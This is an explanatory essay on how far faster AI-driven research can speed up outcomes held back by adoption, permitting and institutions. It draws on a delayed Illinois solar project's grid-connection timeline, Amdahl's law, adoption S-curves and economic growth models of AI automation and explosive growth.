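# Can faster AI research speed up outcomes limited by adoption and institutions?

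## When invention is not what holds a problem back

Many problems persist even though the technology to ease them already exists. People may be slow to adopt it, builders slow to construct it, and authorities slow to permit it or agree on who pays. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of scientific and technical research, and some forecasters expect them to reach superhuman research speed, producing discoveries and designs many times faster than human researchers. How much that would change an outcome depends on how much of the delay comes from missing knowledge. Many of the best-measured cases are in energy, because grid operators and regulators record the date of each step.

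Steward Creek Solar, a project on about 9,500 acres of Lee County, Illinois, is one of them. Its original developer, Hexagon Energy, first requested a grid connection on 9 December 2019, according to *Project PJM-AF2-041*, a page from the energy-data vendor Infrasure. The request went to PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid from northern Illinois to the mid-Atlantic coast. PJM's *Generation Interconnection System Impact Study Report* (2021) lists a proposed opening date of November 2023. The county board approved Hexagon's 2020 permit application, but the project then waited several years for its grid agreement, according to the local newspaper article *Lee County solar project moving forward* (Shaw Local, 2026). The agreement took effect in January 2026. TerraForm Power, the new owner, plans to start building the first phase in 2027 and run it from 2029, nine or ten years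 after the first request.

None of that time was spent on invention. Manufacturers already sell the panels, inverters, transformers and circuit breakers the project needs, and the remaining work is largely design, permitting and construction. PJM's *Facilities Study Report* (2024) estimates that the local utility's share of the work will take 60 months from the signing of the agreement: 21 for detailed design, 29 for permitting and 10 for construction. The 2021 study estimated about 24 months for the same utility's work but left out the time for permits and land rights, so permitting explains most of the difference. The developer has since chosen to build the new substation itself, so the utility's schedule may no longer hold. *Order Accepting Generation Interconnection Agreement* (2026), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate power transmission,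 describes the developer's contractual deadlines, which are not forecasts. The developer must hold its major site permits by October 2029 and have all 600 megawatts of the first phase running by the end of March 2031.

US power projects now take more than five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of July 2026 figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Some take far longer. The SunZia wind farm took twenty years, according to Herschander (2026) in *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built*.

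### Three stages and a binding constraint

Scholars of technology divide the path from an idea to its effects into three stages. Invention creates a new method. Innovation turns the method into a usable product. Diffusion is the product's spread among users, which *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) defines as adoption over time within a population and area of potential adopters. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies these stages to AI in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. In his example, the large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) is the invention, and a code editor that runs on such a model is the innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as organisations, laws and norms adapt. Each stage has its own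 limits on speed. For instance, a model may be capable but too unreliable to sell, and buyers of a finished product still need time to learn it.

Steward Creek is part of the diffusion of solar power, which here includes much more than a customer's decision to buy. A power plant needs a grid connection, land, permits, equipment, finance and a buyer for its electricity, and a failure in any of these can stop it.

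The binding constraint is the input or step whose improvement would most speed up or enlarge the outcome. *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) compares improving the wrong step to adding highway lanes when a toll booth causes the delay. People who expect a great deal from AI use the same idea. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) opens with a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that one should ask which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. The binding constraint can also change. Steward Creek could not proceed until the parties signed its grid agreement in January 2026. After that, its progress depended on the remaining permits and the construction work.

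### How much one faster stage is worth

A short formula gives the gain from speeding up a single stage. Suppose a project takes a total time T, and research takes up a share p of it. Research that runs s times faster needs pT/s in place of pT, while the other stages still need (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

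Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress, much of which is limited by telescopes, laboratories, factories and safety certification. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies it to data approvals, hiring and peer review.

Take a ten-year project with two years of research, so that p is 0.2. If research becomes infinitely fast, p/s falls to zero and the project takes eight years, a speed-up of 1.25. Research that is merely ten times faster already brings the total down to 8.2 years. The whole distance from ten times faster to infinitely fast is therefore worth about ten weeks. Where research takes up most of the time, the picture is very different:

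| Research's share of total time | Research 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90 percent | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The same arithmetic works for any stage. Detailed design takes 35 percent of the utility's 60-month schedule for Steward Creek. Software that finished the design instantly would leave 39 months of permitting and construction, a speed-up of 1.54 times. This substantial gain would come from automating engineering work on one site, without any new discovery.

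The formula assumes that the stages run in sequence and that none has to be repeated. If a developer seeks a permit while engineers are still working on the design, finishing the design early saves no time until the permit arrives. Stages can also repeat. Narayanan cites self-driving cars, which took decades and whose developers had to learn from use. Faster research shortens the engineers' part of each cycle, but they still have to wait for experience on the road.

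The formula can be too pessimistic because of its other assumption, that research leaves the later stages unchanged. A large amount of fast research may replace some of the slow work by getting more out of a scarce input. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers expected computing power for experiments to remain a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. But they thought AI could learn much more from the same computing power by designing experiments better and running some of them at smaller scale. In the ten-year example, a better design that shortens the eight later years by a quarter saves two years, as much as infinitely fast research does. With both improvements, the project takes six years, a speed-up of 1.67.

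### The S-curve and turnover time

The formula describes one project. Across a whole population of users, adoption usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again near saturation. Researchers often describe the curve with the logistic function,

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where F is the share of the final level of adoption, t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half of that level, and k sets the steepness. Turnover time, written Δt, is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. For a logistic curve it equals about 4.4/k.

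If a new kind of heat pump has a turnover time (Δt) of ten years and reaches 10 percent of its eventual market in 2030, it will reach 50 percent in 2035 and 90 percent in 2040. Growth is slow at both ends of the curve, so going from 1 to 99 percent takes about 21 years. Grubler and colleagues approximate this longer period as twice Δt.

After US regulation introduced catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, every new car had one in less than a year. The converters still took ten years to reach 80 percent of the cars on the road and twenty years to reach 98 percent, because the old cars had to wear out first. Inventing the converter earlier might have started this process sooner, but it would not have sped it up, since the pace depended on how long people kept their cars.

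### Five ways AI could still help

Whether AI can shorten the slow stages is a separate matter from whether it can shorten research. There are at least five ways in which it might:

1. Researchers could use AI to find designs that are easier to adopt. Grubler and colleagues observe that technologies spread quickly when they replace an older one with little disruption to the surrounding infrastructure and institutions, and when users gain directly in cost, health or convenience. A solar plant that could share an existing grid connection, for example, might avoid some of the work that Steward Creek requires.

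2. AI could take over analysis and paperwork. PJM told FERC that in-house software, which automated all or part of its studies, report writing and contract drafting, had made it possible to finish studying the group of about 87 projects that includes Steward Creek. Automated checks might also catch costly mistakes. pv magazine USA (2026) reported that a solar developer in Mount Jackson, Virginia, had named the wrong power line in its grid application and might lose five years as a result.

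3. AI could add construction capacity, through robots, better-run factories or better scheduling of crews. PJM lists slow deliveries of equipment as a risk to the utility's schedule at Steward Creek, and more factories would reduce that risk. Crews must also switch off existing lines to connect the new substation, however, and PJM generally allows this only from September to May.

4. AI could improve policy and negotiation. FERC changed its rules on who must acquire land for grid equipment after PJM had completed the relevant studies, so the parties to the Steward Creek agreement had to negotiate special terms. The developer must also settle with the neighbouring grid operator, MISO, over any upgrades its system needs. AI could draft such terms, look for compromises or help officials to write simpler rules, though the parties would still have to consent.

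5. AI could make societies richer or more hurried. Greater wealth would pay for more power lines and more staff in permit offices. As for urgency, Grubler and colleagues note that nuclear power, jet aircraft and fluid catalytic cracking (a method of refining oil) passed unusually quickly through their formative phases, the early periods of testing and small-scale use. All three emerged around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared intellectual property.

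Of these five, only easier designs come from research. The other four (paperwork, building, bargaining and wealth) depend on AI being used elsewhere in the economy. So someone can believe that AI would have connected Steward Creek sooner, even if they think no discovery would have.

### Current ability and the disagreement over speed

AI already does strong research in some fields. Jones points to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which searches for new materials. By late 2026, general-purpose models had also proved theorems that had been open for decades, and they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing part of the research there. These models are weaker at open-ended research, where they tend to reuse existing ideas and have trouble inventing methods as good as the best human ones.

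Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to take decades even if AI keeps improving quickly. Their reason, given in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up are unlikely to be its bottlenecks. They report that leaders in the AI industry, by contrast, have predicted a century of scientific progress within a decade.

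## Growth models in which research is the bottleneck

Forecasts of a century of progress within a decade have some basis in economic theory. In one family of growth models, economies get richer mainly by accumulating ideas, and the number of researchers limits how fast ideas arrive. If machines can do the research, that limit goes away. The most favourable case for faster research rests on these models, but they leave out most of what delayed Steward Creek Solar.

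### The ideas production function

An ideas production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and existing knowledge. Most recent work on AI uses a version from 1995 by Charles I. Jones (a different economist from the Jones cited earlier). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. When λ is below 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice the progress. The exponent β, above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

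Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δR^λ/A^β. As A rises, the same research effort produces slower growth. If λ is 1, research effort must rise in proportion to A^β to keep growth steady.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They estimated β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole, which means that keeping up the same growth rate takes about 15 percent more research (2^0.2) after chips double in performance and 8.6 times as much (2^3.1) after technology in general doubles.

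With only human researchers, research effort cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) shows, in a model of this type, that population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and the intensity of research mainly determine how high the path of output is. By the same reasoning, a one-off increase in research speed would bring a large but limited gain in technology. Suppose AI permanently multiplied all research effort by ten, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 3.1. Technology would at first grow ten times as fast. Growth would then slow as ideas got harder to find, and technology would end up about 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise have been. A hundredfold increase would raise it 4.4 times. For growth to keep speeding up, research effort must rise as technology improves.

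### A loop from technology back to research

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how replacing researchers with machines can make that happen. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research labour equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting CA in place of R in the equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Ideas still get harder to find, but each improvement now also adds researchers, because more of them can run on the same computers. If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is above 1 and the growth rate keeps rising. This produces explosive growth, in which the model's output becomes infinite in finite time. With an exponent of 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so an infinite number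 of doublings fits into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The models are meant to describe growth only until some limit outside the equations takes over.

In another feedback loop, higher output pays for more computers, which run more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again. Something similar may have happened with people. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth rates over the last million years had been roughly proportional to population size. This is consistent with larger populations having more ideas, which in turn helped feed more people. Extra income no longer leads to more children in rich societies, but companies can use it to add computers within a few years.

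### The explosion condition

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the two loops. Their condition for explosive growth is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated in one part of the economy:

- f_Y: producing ordinary goods and services
- f_S: software research
- f_H: hardware research
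- f_A: research on all other technology

The three βs measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in software, hardware and other technology. α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share.

A short derivation shows where the terms come from. Let g stand for a growth rate, and hold the number of people constant. Effective computing power is the amount of hardware multiplied by hardware efficiency and software efficiency. If spending on hardware keeps pace with output, its growth rate is

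g_C = g_Y + g_S + g_H

When computers do a share f_S of the tasks in software research, software research effort grows at f_S × g_C, and software improves at the steady rate g_S = (f_S/β_S) × g_C. Hardware works the same way. Output grows because computers do part of production and because general technology improves, which gives g_Y = (f_Y + f_A/((1−α)β_A)) × g_C. The factor 1 − α appears because better technology also leads to more capital, which raises output further. Adding the three rates gives g_C multiplied by the left-hand side of the condition. If that side is larger than 1, growth in computing power produces even faster growth in computing power.

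With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the condition becomes f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1. The thresholds follow directly:

| Where AI automates tasks | Left-hand side | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four areas equally | 7.54f | 13 percent |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17 percent |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20 percent |
| Software research only | f | Full automation only reaches the threshold |
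| Goods and services only | f | Full automation only reaches the threshold |
| Other research only | 0.54f | Impossible |

The thresholds are low mainly because of the coefficient of 5 on hardware research. It is that large because chips have historically improved by a much larger factor than research effort has grown. If hardware ideas became as hard to find as software ideas (β_H = 1), the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13 to 28 percent.

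Even if AI did all the research outside computing, including research on energy and medicine, the left-hand side would reach only 0.54 (last row). Growth explodes in this model because computers help to make better computers, and new solar panels or drugs add comparatively little to that loop.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors. The model then reached a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years.

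Entering these shares in the condition gives 1 + 0.05 × 6.54, or about 1.33. Growth is explosive if the total exceeds 1. Software research contributes exactly 1, and hardware research contributes 0.25 of the remaining 0.33. Most of the margin over the threshold therefore depends on turning better chip designs into chips, which takes factories. Without the hardware term, the total would be about 1.08, only just enough for explosive growth.

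The value for software is also very uncertain. Tadepalli estimates a figure corresponding to 1/β_S at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the bottom of that range, the total for the simulated scenario falls to 0.78 and growth does not explode. At the top, automating 40 percent of software research would be enough to make growth explode, even with no automation elsewhere. In Tadepalli's simulations with a fixed stock of computers and human researchers, AI progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of cases.

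*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out at 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be increasing, so it may eventually reach 15 percent.

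### Where adoption enters the equations

The explosion condition has no term for permits, construction time or customers' decisions. In the underlying equations, a new idea raises output as soon as someone has it, and higher output immediately leads to more computers.

If institutions forbid machines to do certain tasks, or users refuse to let them, the automated share f is smaller and the economy may never reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish what AI can automate from what it does automate, since regulation or slow diffusion can keep people in the work. If institutions only delay each step, the left-hand side of the condition stays the same, but the economy would reach the threshold later.

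Ord shows that such delays can rule out a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. A singularity requires the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, to approach zero rapidly. If each round has a fixed minimum length, growth may still speed up, but there is no singularity. A new chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, so a loop that needs a new factory each time could complete only two or three rounds in the six years of the simulation. The software loop is much shorter because a company can install a better algorithm on computers it already owns.

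The research group Epoch AI included some of these physical delays in *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. It has three parts. The first turns investment in chips and AI research into effective computing power. The second converts that computing power into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The third calculates economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

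GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. To add an amount I to the stock of ordinary capital K, the economy has to spend

I + aI²/(2K)

where a sets how costly speed is. If a is one year, expanding the capital stock by 10 percent in a year costs 5 percent more than the capital itself, and doubling it in a year costs 50 percent more. For computing hardware the cost rises even more steeply, because of supply chains and chip factories, and about 30 percent of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

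These adjustment costs are an improvement, but they only make building faster more expensive. They set no minimum time, so someone with enough money can build as fast as they like. Steward Creek's developer needed a signed grid agreement and could not have obtained one in 2021 by paying more. The model also has a single planner make all decisions to maximise the welfare of a typical household. The planner uses AI wherever the benefits exceed the costs, so nobody has to learn about a product, trust it or vote for it. Epoch AI says it might later add regulations that restrict automation.

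*GATE* also assumes that AI improves only hardware and software, while all other technology stays constant. The model therefore can't be used to estimate the value of research that improves batteries or construction methods, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this omission may make its growth estimates too low.

| Model | When a new idea takes effect | Permits and construction time | Decisions by users |
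|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | At once, within AI research; the wider economy is outside the model | Absent | Absent |
| Davidson and colleagues' condition | At once | No term | No term |
| GATE | At once for software; with new purchases for hardware | Faster building costs more; no permits | One planner decides |
| Cunningham and colleagues | At once in the equations | Discussed in the text only | Discussed in the text only |

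Cunningham and colleagues think the missing factors could matter. They point out that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at developing better algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, while the abilities that matter for most of the economy improve more slowly. In that case, output could still grow at an ordinary pace even during an explosion in AI research.

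### Does most growth come from research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question the importance of research itself in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), where R&D stands for research and development. Their evidence is the record of American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. They divide up that growth as follows:

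- Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, contributed about 0.8 points.
- Private R&D accounted for about 0.2 of those 0.8 points, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.
- Public R&D accounted for another quarter of the 0.8 points, or 0.2, according to work by Fieldhouse and Mertens.
- Capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker, contributed about half of the 1.9 points.

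R&D therefore explains 0.4 of 1.9 points, about a fifth. Much of the remaining productivity growth came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods. Erdil and Barnett accept that a machine that did only R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think the same machine would be worth more doing ordinary work. They estimate that 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent, around five times the effect of 1 percent more R&D, and that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

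Their arithmetic is right, but it understates the contribution of research because it leaves out the investment that research prompts. Firms buy new equipment partly because research has produced better equipment. In a standard growth model with a labour share of 0.6, each point of growth in total factor productivity produces about 1.67 points of growth in labour productivity once investment has responded. On that basis the contribution of R&D rises from 0.4 to 0.67 points, or 35 percent of the total. It would reach 70 percent if R&D were responsible for all growth in total factor productivity, which Erdil and Barnett consider implausible because productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons.

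Erdil and Barnett use spending as a cross-check. American firms and governments invest about $5 trillion a year in capital, compared with $1 trillion for private R&D, and this five-to-one ratio matches the relative contributions of the two to growth. The match is weaker support than it looks, because companies decide how much to spend on research by what they expect to earn from it, and Erdil and Barnett say that most of the benefit goes to others. Spending could match the private returns even if the value to society were much higher.

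Although research contributed only a small share in the past, much more of it could have a large effect. If R&D ran ten times faster and its results spread as quickly as before, its 0.4 points could become 4 points for a while, until ideas got harder to find. But adoption would have to keep up, and new technologies have often taken a long time to come into use.

Outside computing, the explosion condition supports Erdil and Barnett, because it gives automation in ordinary production a weight of 1 and automation in general research a weight of 0.54. They get a similar ratio from Bloom and colleagues' estimates, which imply that 1 percent more R&D raises output by about 0.3 percent, half the effect of labour. The disagreement is about software and hardware research. Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI researchers could improve software for long without more computers for experiments. They observe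 that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest progress in software, each at three to four times a year. If the two depend on each other, a software explosion would soon be limited by the supply of new chips.

Erdil and Barnett expect research to be hard to automate. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists perform from a US government survey of occupations and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others involved things like handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They concluded that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research.

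Critics have replied that AI research is a special case. Researchers' salaries are high, so even expensive AI workers would be worth using. Few regulations apply, mistakes usually do little harm, and the companies building the AI know the work very well. Research on chips could add a second feedback loop even if software ran out of easy improvements. Some critics also object to measuring outcomes by economic output, because a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it added to national income. Others point out that coding tools had only just become good when Erdil and Barnett wrote, so the lack of a research boom by then was poor evidence about the future.

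The evidence from 2026 favours the critics on the order of events, at least for AI research, because AI has moved into its own research faster than into most other businesses. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This evidence doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett's main claim, which is about where most of the economic value will come from. But the benefits they expect from broad automation still depend on adoption by thousands of firms that have barely changed how they work.

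## Growth models in which other tasks limit output

The explosion condition depends on how many tasks AI has automated, but not on how slowly people do the rest. In effect, it assumes that enough machine work can make up for any human delay. Other growth models instead treat every task as essential, so slow tasks limit total output however fast the others become.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this approach to study AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated the economy as a set of tasks performed by people or machines, with machines gradually taking over more of them. Bottlenecks may limit growth in their model, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. This description follows *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), in which Charles Jones and Tonetti build on the 2019 paper. Benjamin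 Jones has separately modelled AI in research.

### Substitution and weak links

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, people use about 10σ percent more of it relative to the others. When σ is 0.5, they use only 5 percent more, so the cheaper task's share of spending falls. When σ is above 1, its share rises. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that no amount of the other tasks can replace it if it is missing. An essential task that limits total output because it improves slowly is called a weak link.

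The economist Michael Kremer published an early model of this kind in 1993. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle.

Computers provide some evidence on σ. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income paid to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, according to Jones and Tonetti. A σ below 1 would produce such a fall. One reason, Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

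Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for substitution between capital and labour, but those estimates include firms' ability to shift more tasks to machines when wages rise. With a fixed division of tasks, the value should be lower.

### What infinite productivity is worth

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and leaves the others unchanged. Let Y₁ be the output of the first group and Y₀ the output of the second. Total output Y follows from

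Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₀Y₀^((σ−1)/σ) + a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ)

where a₀ and a₁ are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of total cost. Call the cost share of the first group s. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the Y₁ term shrinks to zero as Y₁ becomes infinite. The right-hand side falls to 1 − s of its old value. Solving for Y gives

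new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, and infinitely productive software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. At this value of σ, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for an infinitely fast stage, with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

The other case covers all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume this work accounts for half of labour income, or one third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, output rises by 19 percent (a factor of 1.5^0.43).

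| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but 5 percent of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The value of σ hardly affects the result for software but strongly affects the result for cognitive work. According to Conversable Economist, the later journal version of Charles Jones's essay also gives a gain of 19 percent, but for replacing half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2, the value the blog Bayesian Investor reports from a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

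The 19 percent figure also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing new. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, they would double the labour there, and output would rise by about 48 percent before any new investment. That is two and a half times the original figure, but still a small gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

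### The same arithmetic inside research

Benjamin Jones applies this reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. In his model, three things determine how much AI speeds up progress:

- the share of research tasks that AI can perform
- how productive AI is at those tasks
- how strongly the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks

In a field that spends a third of its budget on machines and has bottlenecks equivalent to σ = 0.5, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.25 if the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which Jones co-wrote, found that σ was about 0.5 in the median field, although it measured substitution between people on a team rather than between people and machines.

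Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5 for the same numbers. The result here is 2.25 because the laboratory no longer has to spend a third of its money on machines, so it can buy 1.5 times as much of everything else (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25).

AI could also take over some of the tasks that human researchers do. If its productivity at these tasks is still infinite, progress becomes 4 times as fast when AI takes over a quarter of them and 225 times as fast when it takes over 90 percent. Even with infinite productivity, AI must take over slightly more than half of them to make progress ten times as fast. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than its skill at any one of them.

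This helps to explain why AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where nearly all of the work is reasoning. Drug development and particle physics also need experiments. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks in the example, and microscopes, accelerators and other equipment do the rest, even infinitely intelligent AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

Jones adds that an economy faces a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back research within a field, and slow fields hold back the whole economy. Solar cells could improve ten times faster without overall growth speeding up nearly as much.

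### Seventy years of automation

These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, but in practice it keeps growing. To find out how much this growth has mattered, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines had performed in each decade since 1950. They asked ChatGPT for these shares because no statistical office records them.

They first used its Deep Research tool to list 100 or more tasks that were essential to a sector throughout the period and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what fraction of each task was automated in years about a decade apart, and took a simple average. For American private business, the automated share rose from about 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The automation rate, x, is the average share of the remaining human tasks that firms automated each year, about 1.7 percent.

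From x, Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines had improved relative to people:

1. Productivity growth expressed as a gain to labour was 2.3 percent a year.
2. Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks, which accounts for x/(1 − σ), or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 points of that growth.
3. About −0.1 points remain for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of growth.
4. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital received 35 percent of income. For machines to explain the growth, they must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

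The data are already adjusted for education, which makes the estimate of almost no human improvement less surprising. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a graduate in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

They also calculated that if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no tasks beyond those already automated in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Even in a model without permits or slow customers, most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks.

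All of this depends on ChatGPT's answers, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". When they halved the automation rate, the advantage of machines in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it became negative. They gave no figure for the 1950 experiment in that case. Since the method gives only a minimum for the advantage, machines may still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it. Jones and Tonetti plan to measure the uncertainty by repeating the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary but not whether they all err in the same direction.

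### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti added an ideas production function for their forecasts. A fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply. More automation raises output, which pays for more research.

| | History continues | All machines improve like computers |
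|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Almost 10 percent by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not within 75 years | Shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If historical trends continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 percent to people forever. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, while permanent human tasks pull growth down towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve in the model.

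The fast case makes the extreme assumption that care homes and building sites improve as fast as the computer industry. It also starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the average growth in American income per person since 1870. Even so, the explosion takes decades, because growth becomes infinite only when the last human tasks have been automated.

Jones and Tonetti label their numbers preliminary, and the numbers have changed. According to Balsinde (2026), their February 2026 estimates in *Past Automation and Future AI* put the machines' advantage at 5 points and infinite income under full automation about two centuries away. Charles Jones's May slides showed growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case. Growth in the slow case has changed less, from 2.5 percent in the March paper to 2.6 percent in the May slides.

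### How fast automation would have to be

Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that can learn many kinds of task. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings and caring for dementia patients at night for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects general-purpose robots around the same time. After that, σ would matter much less, because human labour would no longer limit output.

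Davidson and colleagues likewise show that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's equations make it possible to work out the speed required. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, the output that their labour can support rises by x/(1 − σ) percent a year. It rises by a further h percent as they get better at those tasks. To sustain growth at a rate g, the two together must at least equal g:

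x ≥ (1 − σ)(g − h)

The share of tasks left to people must shrink each year by at least (1 − σ) times the gap between the desired growth rate and the rate at which people improve.

The same expression gives the approximate value that x must exceed for growth in the model to become self-reinforcing. With g set to the present growth of total output, about 3 percent a year, σ = 0.3 and h = 0.5 percent, this threshold is 1.75 percent. American business has averaged 1.7 percent, just below this, and the computer industry has averaged 4.2 percent. A small error in ChatGPT's answers could therefore put the economy on either side of the threshold. Growth only just above the threshold speeds up very slowly, so crossing it would not bring a sudden boom.

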